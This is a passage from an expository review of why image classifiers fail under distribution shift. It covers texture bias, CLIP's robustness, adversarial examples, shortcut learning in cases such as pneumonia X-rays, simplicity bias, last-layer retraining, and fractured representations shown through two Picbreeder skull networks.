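On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people favoured shape over texture about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22%. ResNet-50's figure rose to 81% when it was retrained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The network's design had not changed, so its preference for texture came largely from the training pictures.

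Later work also weakened the original conclusion. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that they could read an object's shape from the hidden layers of networks whose answers followed texture, so the networks encoded shape but made little use of it. Randomly blurring the training pictures and changing their colours made networks rely more on shape. By 2023, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues had trained a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters whose shape bias was 87%, close to the human figure.

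Shape bias is a ratio, however, so a network can have a high shape bias and still be poor at recognising shapes. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports that, when pictures had no shading or other signs of depth, five leading networks classified 35% of them correctly by shape and 27% by texture. Their shape bias was about 56%, a mild preference for shape, but people classified 87% correctly by shape. The tests differed, since people knew which cue to name while the networks assigned probabilities to both. Even so, the networks reached only 61% when either a shape or a texture answer counted as correct.

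*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests networks on pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, arranged to show two different objects. A network gets credit only if it recognises both objects, which it cannot do from the patches alone. Of the 86 networks tested, DINOv2 and some image-text models scored near the top. Networks with higher scores were also more robust to noise, a good reason to think the test measures something useful.

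Mugihiko Kato and Biyu J. He of New York University and their colleagues published the largest recent comparison of image classifiers with people in *iScience* on September 17, 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs. Some pictures were solid black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur. Others filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the inner details but removed the usual outline. No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and every network did worse than people when only the overall shape was available.

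Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents this as a structural problem that more data or larger networks will not solve. The experiment doesn't establish that, because a weakness shared by 200 existing networks could come from their designs or from similarities in their training. Voss also lists different training data among the study's suggested remedies.

There is also direct evidence that scale helps. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 50 people and 1,038 networks tried to recognise everyday objects from broken-up black-and-white pictures. The team's earlier paper on the experiment, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), reported that most of the networks barely beat chance, but those trained on about five billion pictures began to approach human accuracy.

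Chatbots that accept pictures may have a different weakness. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), these chatbots could match two vaguely drawn spoons, which have almost no texture, but were poor at judging whether the gaps in two circles were in the same place.

### Accuracy beyond what familiar conditions predict

A network can do better on altered pictures simply because it is better at everything. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used a quantity called effective robustness. They plotted the accuracy of many ordinary classifiers in familiar conditions against their accuracy under a shift and found that the points lay close to a smooth curve, $\beta$. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is its height above that curve:

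$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)).$$

Suppose ordinary classifiers with 70% accuracy on familiar photographs score 58% after a shift, and those with 80% score 69%. A classifier with 75% should then score about 63.5%. If it actually scores 70%, the difference of 6.5 points is its effective robustness. A second classifier that starts at 80% and also scores 70% after the shift has an effective robustness of only 1 point.

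Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers and found that most had almost no effective robustness to natural shifts such as those in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Methods that protected classifiers against artificial damage rarely helped with new photographs, so a good score on blurred pictures is a poor guide to performance under natural shifts.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, by Radford, Kim and colleagues, describes CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP was far more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images than earlier classifiers with similar ImageNet accuracy. It has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained both networks on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text, so that a picture's list would resemble the list for its own text more than the lists for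 other texts. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match, so it needs no ImageNet training examples.

Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier with the same accuracy on ImageNet. The difference between the two in accuracy on other datasets therefore gives a rough estimate of CLIP's effective robustness.

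| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| Paintings, toys and other depictions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways, any of which might have produced these gains. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* and found that the gains came from the variety of the training pictures. They recovered the original captions of about 464,000 ImageNet photographs and trained networks on the captioned photographs using CLIP's method. These networks were no more robust than their accuracy predicted, so learning from text was not enough. The team also trained networks without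 text on a more varied collection of pictures, and these were about as robust as networks trained on the same collection using CLIP's method.

But CLIP's 400 million training pictures might have included near copies of the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They took a large public collection of captioned pictures and compared it with ImageNet's training set. For each test picture, they found the most similar ImageNet photograph and removed every picture in the collection that was more similar to the test picture than that photograph was. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures lost accuracy on some tests but still did well overall, so near copies explain only a small part of the gain.

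The same group later trained CLIP models only on natural photographs for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), leaving out drawings, paintings and other depictions. These models did much worse on depictions. Much of CLIP's success with sketches therefore depended on having seen other sketches, though these did not have to be nearly identical.

This makes CLIP's effective robustness hard to interpret. The measure treats ImageNet photographs as familiar and sketches as unfamiliar, which is right for ResNet-101 but not for CLIP. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) predicted accuracy from several test sets chosen to cover each model's training data, and CLIP's advantage shrank. A user who needs to classify sketches still benefits from the full 35 points, but much of that gain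 comes from CLIP being familiar with more conditions, and less from it handling unfamiliar ones better.

Further training on a narrower dataset can also undo some of the benefit of broad training. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly.

CLIP's training on text also introduced a new weakness. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

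### Noise chosen to cause an error

A picture altered on purpose to make a network fail is called an adversarial example, like Beery's pig. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed how simple the calculation can be. Whereas training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, the attacker adjusts the picture to increase it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

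The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a network's classification changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%.

Such tiny changes can alter a network's output because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a network computes a weighted total of these values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the total adds 150,528 × 0.007 × 0.01, or about 10.5. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 0.03. This is why a network can classify a picture with ordinary grain correctly and still fail when the noise is fainter but computed to change its output.

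The main defence against adversarial pictures is to generate them during training and teach the network the right answers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The attacker could change each brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 3.5%. The defended network scored 45.8% under attack, but only 87.3% on clean pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 74% at the same noise limit. This was still well below the score for people, who reached about 90% because the noise makes some of the pictures ambiguous.

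Researchers disagree about what the noise exploits. The natural assumption is that it finds defects in the network, places where the learned function behaves erratically because training never corrected it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued against this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In their account, a feature is any number $f(x)$ that one can compute from a picture. With two categories, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still tends to agree after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

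$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x + \delta)\right] > 0.$$

A feature can be useful without being robust. For example, a faint pattern that people do not notice might really be more common in pictures of cats. On this view, an attacker adds that pattern to a picture of a dog, and the network responds to a cue that normally helps it identify cats.

One experiment tested whether the noise that fools an image classifier carries information that also holds for real pictures. Researchers added noise to each training picture in CIFAR-10 so that a trained network gave a randomly chosen answer, then relabelled the picture with that answer. A picture of a dog might be relabelled "cat", for example. To a person, nearly all the new labels were wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures correctly, when guessing would give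 10%. In a stricter version, every dog received the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible animal would lead it to wrong answers in the test. It still scored 43.7%, so the noise must have carried information that also holds for real pictures.

Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeating the relabelling experiment with noise computed to fool one network but not others of the same kind. This time the new network learned nothing useful about real pictures, so some adversarial examples exploit the defects of a single network. But noise made for one network often fools another, and shared features explain that better than separate defects do.

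Researchers also dispute how useful such features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that these features help networks that learn from labels but are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. Robust features helped both. The faint patterns probably predict the labels in a particular collection, but they are a poor general description of what the pictures show.

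Noise designed to fool image classifiers may affect people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, and the noise made the intended mistakes somewhat more likely.

In Madry and colleagues' work, defending a network against adversarial examples lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by almost eight percentage points. This drop would be surprising if adversarial examples were only defects, but one would expect it if the defence had stopped the network from using cues that usually work.

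## Why does training favour cues that later stop working?

The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle and the classifiers that relied on texture or background had all learned shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treat many such failures as one problem. They define a shortcut as a rule that does well on held-out examples from the training distribution but fails on other cases where the intended rule would still work.

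In one simple example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other places. Nothing in the training pictures could have shown that shape was the intended cue, because position gave the right answer every time, as did size, since the moons were smaller.

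Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on the walls. The rats had seemed to be using small differences in the colour of the walls, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems but 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana.

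About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH scans. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without looking at any of them, would give an AUC of 0.861. A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the scans.

To test whether this cue was responsible, the team built training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two systems changed.

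| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Score at the same hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital was correlated with the diagnosis, the better the network did on the usual test. Its score on the Indiana data fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

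The second network could identify the hospital without the metal token that technicians place beside the patient, although people often retell this story as one about the token. The token shows up on the scan and was a strong clue, but cropping it out would not have removed the shortcut. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Geirhos and colleagues also write that the pneumonia network did well "without learning much about pneumonia at all", which overstates the case. The network still scored 0.815 on scans that all came from Indiana, and recognising the hospital cannot help to rank scans from the same place.

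The problem extends beyond this pair of hospitals. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that COVID-19 detectors lost half of their predictive performance on scans from a different source. Training on scans from a single region, which the researchers had expected to contain fewer shortcuts, did not prevent the loss.

### Ninety per cent against ninety-five

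A small calculation shows why training can favour the wrong cue even when everything works as it should. Suppose a classifier uses two cues, the animal's shape and the background, to tell cows from camels, which are equally common. Shape matches the label in 90% of the training photographs, since some animals are half hidden. The background, grass for cows and sand for camels, matches it in 95%. Errors in the two cues are independent.

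The best way to combine such cues is to weight each one by its log-odds, the logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong:

$$w_{\text{shape}} = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.2, \qquad w_{\text{background}} = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9.$$

Each cue counts as +1 if it points to a cow and −1 if it points to a camel, and the classifier answers "cow" if the weighted total is positive. When the cues agree, the classifier gives the answer they share. When they disagree, the background determines the answer because its weight is larger by 0.7. The classifier therefore always gives the answer that the background suggests, whatever the shape.

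A classifier that tells cows from camels by background alone scores 95% in training, where 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. It scores 50% if the backgrounds are random and 5% if the proportions are reversed. A classifier that used only shape would score 90% in all three conditions.

More photographs from the same source would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Out of every 1,000, the cues disagree on 140, and the background is right on 95 of those and the shape on 45. A developer who compared the two classifiers on held-back photographs would also choose the background one, which scores five percentage points higher.

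D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the training distribution rewards the wrong rule. They mention a skin cancer network that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The marks reflect the doctor's opinion, which may rest on information that isn't in the picture, so the most accurate network on that data has to use them. The marks would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

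The ink is a consequence of the diagnosis, and a consequence often predicts better than a cause. Gershman, in *Lecture 15*, works this out for a quantity $s$ that has a cause $x_a$ and an effect $x_b$. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the random variation in $s$ that the cause leaves unexplained, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the random variation added to the effect, the best estimate is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_b^2}\, x_a + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_b^2}\, x_b.$$

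With $\sigma_s^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.25$, the cause gets a weight of 0.2 and the effect 0.8. As the effect becomes less noisy, the weight on the cause shrinks towards zero. Gershman concludes that a learner cannot find the lasting cause without variation that separates it from the effect.

### Simple cues come first

In the cow example, training favoured the shortcut because it was more accurate. Training can also favour a shortcut that is only as accurate as the useful cue, or even less accurate, if the shortcut is easier to learn. Researchers call training's tendency to find simple rules simplicity bias.

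Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to get the label right. When the researchers shuffled the digits, the networks' outputs moved with them. Shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference. Yet the vehicles were learnable, since a network trained on that half alone reached 95.4%.

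Another experiment used artificial data in which the simple cue was less accurate. A single cut-off on one input number predicted the label with 95% accuracy. Each of the other numbers predicted it perfectly, but only through seven alternating bands of values. The networks used the simple number, ignored the rest and scored about 95% on the test. When the simple number was removed, they learned the bands and scored 100%.

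Training favours these cues in large part because the network learns them faster. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracked a network learning to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and found that the part of its output due to the background settled much faster than the part due to the bird. Once a quickly learned cue gives the right answer, training does little to teach the network a slower one. With the usual loss, each example pushes on the network's output in proportion to the probability the network assigns to wrong answers. An example whose correct answer has a probability of 99% therefore pushes only a fiftieth as hard as one whose correct answer has a probability of 50%.

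This behaviour is not a quirk of one experiment. Shah and colleagues proved that, on a simplified version of their data, a small network trained in the standard way relies almost entirely on the simple cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for another artificial task.

### When the cues tie

When neither accuracy nor simplicity determines which rule a network learns, the result is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in their fifty copies of ResNet-50. Comparing copies can distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the data favour the wrong rule and every copy should have the same defect. With underspecification, copies should agree on familiar cases but differ on unfamiliar ones.

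The team also tested a much stronger classifier, already trained on 300 million photographs, to see whether such broad training would reduce the effect of chance. They made 30 copies of this network and trained each further on ImageNet with different random choices. The copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On photographs with severely reduced contrast, they averaged 46.2%, and the standard deviation was 1.9 points, roughly twenty times as large.

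Two copies also gave different labels to 9% of ordinary photographs and 25% of ObjectNet's photographs of the same categories. Some of that increase is inevitable, because the copies make more mistakes on ObjectNet and so have more chances to differ. But their accuracies on ObjectNet also varied more than random errors would explain. Broad training had made the classifier much better under both shifts, but its ImageNet score still didn't fully determine how it would behave under them.

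### What fits into one bit

A network may still encode a cue that it gives little weight. It matters whether compression can remove the cue altogether, because a cue the network has kept is much easier to start using again.

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, is the standard way to describe the trade-off. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $T$ the representation. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. The best representation minimises

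$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term measures how much information the representation keeps about the input, the second measures how much it keeps about the label, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

In the cow example, a yes-or-no cue that matches the label with probability $q$ carries $1 - H(q)$ bits about it, where $H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. The background carries about $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$ bits, and the shape about $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. A representation with room for only one of these cues should therefore keep the background.

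Keeping both cues would raise the information about the label by only 0.12 bits, to 0.83, but would require storing 0.58 more bits about the input. If the options are to keep neither cue, just one or both, keeping only the background is best for any $\beta$ from about 1.4 to 5.1.

No later layer can undo this choice. A cow on sand and a camel on sand produce the same $T$, and every later layer works only from $T$, so it must treat them alike. In general, for any function $g$ that the later layers compute,

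$$I(g(T);\text{shape}) \le I(T;\text{shape}).$$

During training, $T$ gives some indirect information about the shape, because images with grass usually show a cow. If the background becomes random, $T$ gives no information about the shape, so a prediction based only on $T$ can do no better than guessing.

Real networks have far more room than this; the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 holds 2,048 numbers. The usual loss rewards well-judged confidence as well as right answers. With both cues, the cow classifier can assign 99% probability to its answer when they agree and only 68% when they disagree, which lowers its average loss from 0.29 to 0.17 bits without changing any of its answers. Training therefore favours keeping the shape cue, but experiments are needed to show whether networks actually keep it.

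### Is the useful cue still there?

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network as usual, froze every layer except the last, and replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small balanced set in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The new layer computes only weighted sums of the frozen layers' outputs, so it cannot use a cue that does not appear in those outputs.

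The main dataset, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The researchers measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background and reported the lowest. Retraining the last layer raised that figure from 74.9% to 92.9%. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people were men, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points in each case because the retrained networks gave up a cue that usually works.

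A network still learned the bird cue when no training picture showed a bird against the wrong background. It got only 38.4% right on its worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit in the top half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the pictures, the new last layer could predict the label from the other half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. The exception was pictures that paired digits with vehicles, when the digit always matched the label.

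*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) looked more closely at that exception, the case in which Shah and colleagues found that the network ignored the vehicle. Each of its pictures paired a digit with one of ten kinds of object, and the digit always revealed the label. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, well below the 88% of a network trained without the shortcut. But the network trained with the shortcut could still tell vehicles from animals 97% of the time. It had apparently kept the broad category and either lost some of the detail or stored it in a form that the last layer's weighted sums could not recover.

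Other follow-up work has found limits to last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on medical data and found that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), the method works by reducing the network's reliance on the part that handles the shortcut. That part may not be separate from the rest when data are limited or when the shortcut is about as complex as the useful cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* goes further and calls it a tenuous assumption that networks learn both cues and merely weight them badly.

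In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why the method sometimes seemed to work even without balanced data. They found that it helped mainly because the data used to retrain the layer was better balanced than the original training set, sometimes unintentionally. When the balance was the same, retraining did no better than ordinary training. In the cow example, a last layer retrained on photographs with random backgrounds gives the background a weight of $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$ and keeps a weight of 2.2 for the shape. If it were retrained on photographs like the original ones, it would learn the original weights again.

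These experiments suggest that the one-bit calculation usually overstates the risk that real networks will lose the useful cue. Networks tend to retain it if the training data contain even a few exceptions to the shortcut. They are most likely to lose it when there are no exceptions and the shortcut is much simpler than the useful cue.

### Should compression make a network robust?

If compression can remove a useful cue, it should also remove useless ones. A compact rule has no room for accidental details, such as a scratch on one photograph, so one might expect the networks that compress most to be the most robust. Freeborn partly supports this view, because he counts a pattern as real if it compresses the data and predicts them much better than chance.

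The argument works for details that vary independently of the label. Suppose half of the cows and half of the camels face left. Storing the direction would take one bit and give no information about the label, so compression drops it. The classifier will then still work if all the camels in later photographs face the same way.

The background also varies, but it varies with the label. Keeping the shape instead would lose 0.18 bits of information about the label and save no bits, so compression keeps the background.

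Compression can favour the brittle rule when a detail never varied in training. For the robots that reached for the milk's usual place, "move to this spot" was a shorter rule than "find the milk and move to it".

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) changed the variation in the training data without changing the number of parameters in the model. They trained simple linear classifiers on an artificial version of the cow problem, with five numbers for the animal and five for the background. The animal numbers determined the label exactly but were on a scale a hundred times smaller. The background matched the animal in 95% to 99% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the backgrounds in the test, classifiers trained in the ordinary way got 40% to 47% of the answers wrong. Those trained with invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for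 cues that hold across several environments, did no better. When the researchers shuffled the backgrounds in training as well, classifiers trained in the ordinary way made no errors.

The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest total description. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to write down, plus an average of $D(p)$ extra bits for each of the $N$ training examples because its predictions are imperfect:

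$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

Suppose a rule based on shape takes 10,000 more bits to write down than one based on colour but saves 0.2 bits per example. The shape rule gives the shorter total only beyond 50,000 examples.

To test the theory, researchers trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. In one setting, the digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable cue than its shape, and the networks switched from colour to shape as the data grew. In another, the pictures carried small watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did, but only for a network that had memorised many separate patterns. With more data, these networks switched from shape to the watermarks. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

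The pressure towards short descriptions can lead a network to learn a shortcut or to avoid one. More data helps when the robust rule is more accurate but more complex. It can do harm when a complex shortcut predicts better, and it changes nothing in the cow example, where the background is the more accurate cue from the start. Marty and colleagues suggest that broad earlier training helps by making the robust rule easier to learn, since the network already has part of it.

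The best evidence for the opposite view comes from *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). Across many datasets and network designs, taking larger steps when adjusting the parameters made networks both more robust to shortcuts and more compressible, meaning that one can delete many of their neurons without losing much accuracy. Being compressible in this sense is different from keeping little information about the input. The experiments show that the two properties appear together under large steps, but not that one produces the other. Barsbey and colleagues trace the robustness to confident mistakes on the examples that contradict the shortcut. Such examples made up between 2.5% and 10% of their artificial training sets, and without any, the network would have no such mistakes to learn from.

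## Can two networks behave alike and be organised differently inside?

The fifty copies of ResNet-50 scored alike on ordinary photographs but differently on pixelated ones, so a harder test could distinguish them. In a more extreme case, two networks give the same output for every possible input. No test of their outputs could distinguish them, but one might be far easier to build on than the other.

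In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to produce the worse kind of organisation, which they call a fractured entangled representation. Fracture means that separate pieces of a network do the same job in different contexts, as if it had one mechanism for counting bricks and another for counting apples. Entanglement means that things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

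The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation, in which the network has each capability once and reuses it wherever it applies (unified), and separate capabilities do not interfere with each other (factored). Kumar and colleagues compare the two kinds of network to a program full of copied and pasted code and a program that defines each function once. Both programs may run correctly, but the first is harder to change. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the hypothesis more formally, as the claim that two representations can match on everything observed and still disagree under an intervention.

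### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers can rarely look at everything a network does, so Kumar and colleagues used networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and its distance from the centre, $d$, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel gives the whole picture, which is a complete record of its behaviour. Plotting any hidden neuron's activity at every pixel gives another picture, so one can see how the drawing builds up layer by layer.

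The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site randomly changed the parents' networks to produce the next 15. Users could publish a picture for others to breed further. The networks began small and occasionally gained a neuron or a connection. Users didn't need to aim for a particular picture, and most of the notable ones turned up by accident. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull.

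To make the second skull, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the Picbreeder network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights (the parameters on its connections) with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel. The resulting image looks identical to the original.

The hidden neurons look very different in the two networks. In the Picbreeder network, most of the pictures are symmetrical from an early layer on, and recognisable parts such as the eyes and mouth have their own neurons. The whole network contains only 24 distinct pictures. The trained network's patterns are irregular and finely detailed, and the symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers without it.

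A little algebra shows why this matters when a weight changes. Suppose an early neuron computes $u = 2e^{-x^2} - 1$, one of the functions available in Picbreeder. It has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. If every later layer depends on $x$ only through $u$, the picture is

$$f(x, y) = F(u, y),$$

which is symmetrical whatever the weights in $F$ are. Changing one of them may widen the jaw, but it will widen both sides. A network that draws the left and right halves by separate routes has no such guarantee, because a weight can affect one half and leave the other alone.

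When Kumar and colleagues varied the weights one at a time, one weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the skull's mouth. Another made the skull wink, which broke its symmetry but in an orderly way. In the trained network, the changes distorted the skull and nearly always broke its symmetry. The published examples show each network at its best, but the team also released the full set. They got similar results with a butterfly and an apple. For example, one weight in the Picbreeder apple network swings the stem from side to side.

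Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was well organised along combinations of neurons rather than single ones. They redrew its activity along the directions in which it varied most, which made it only slightly tidier. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, and the Picbreeder network still produced sensible variations while the trained one produced distortions.

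### From a skull to a language model

The skull example is enough to show that a network can produce perfect outputs without being well organised inside. The argument about large models begins from this point.

The argument also requires the organisation to affect later learning. Training consists of many small changes to the weights, so if most small changes to a network ruin the skull, that network should be harder to train on a second face. This is plausible, but Kumar and colleagues did not train the two networks on a second face to check.

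Kumar and colleagues also claim that training towards a fixed target usually leads to fracture and entanglement. Their direct evidence comes from three pictures, plus versions of the trained networks that use the more standard function max(0, z). They also cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who gave Picbreeder's evolutionary method a target picture and no human guidance. The method produced much larger networks than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target may matter more than the training algorithm.

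The proposed explanation is the order of learning. The Picbreeder skull inherited symmetry from its ancestors, while the other network was trained directly on the finished picture. Language models, similarly, are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model needs some arithmetic for calculus before it has learned a good general method for arithmetic, so training may produce a separate, makeshift version used only for calculus.

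The last step in the argument is that large models have this problem, and the evidence for it is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but answered 10 every time for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

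These examples are consistent with the hypothesis, but they can also be explained without it. Replacing every other word in a sentence is harder than replacing numbers because the new words also have to make grammatical sense together. Kumar and colleagues see the influence of grammar as a sign of entanglement, but a model with one good method for replacing items could still make more mistakes with words than with numbers. They also cite research on how models add, including the two paths that Claude uses for 36 + 59. Two paths that work together on every sum are not fractured in the sense defined above. They would be fractured if the model used one pair of paths for sums about money and another pair for sums about animals.

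GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the chickens. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the model may have merged its separate ways of adding, or may just have covered more cases while staying fractured. Both are possible, so neither success nor failure on such questions can settle how a network is organised inside, and experiments on its internals are needed.

Kumar and colleagues call their work a position paper. They acknowledge that other uses of gradient training might avoid the problem, and that more data or a different network design might fix it.

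### What else differed between the skulls

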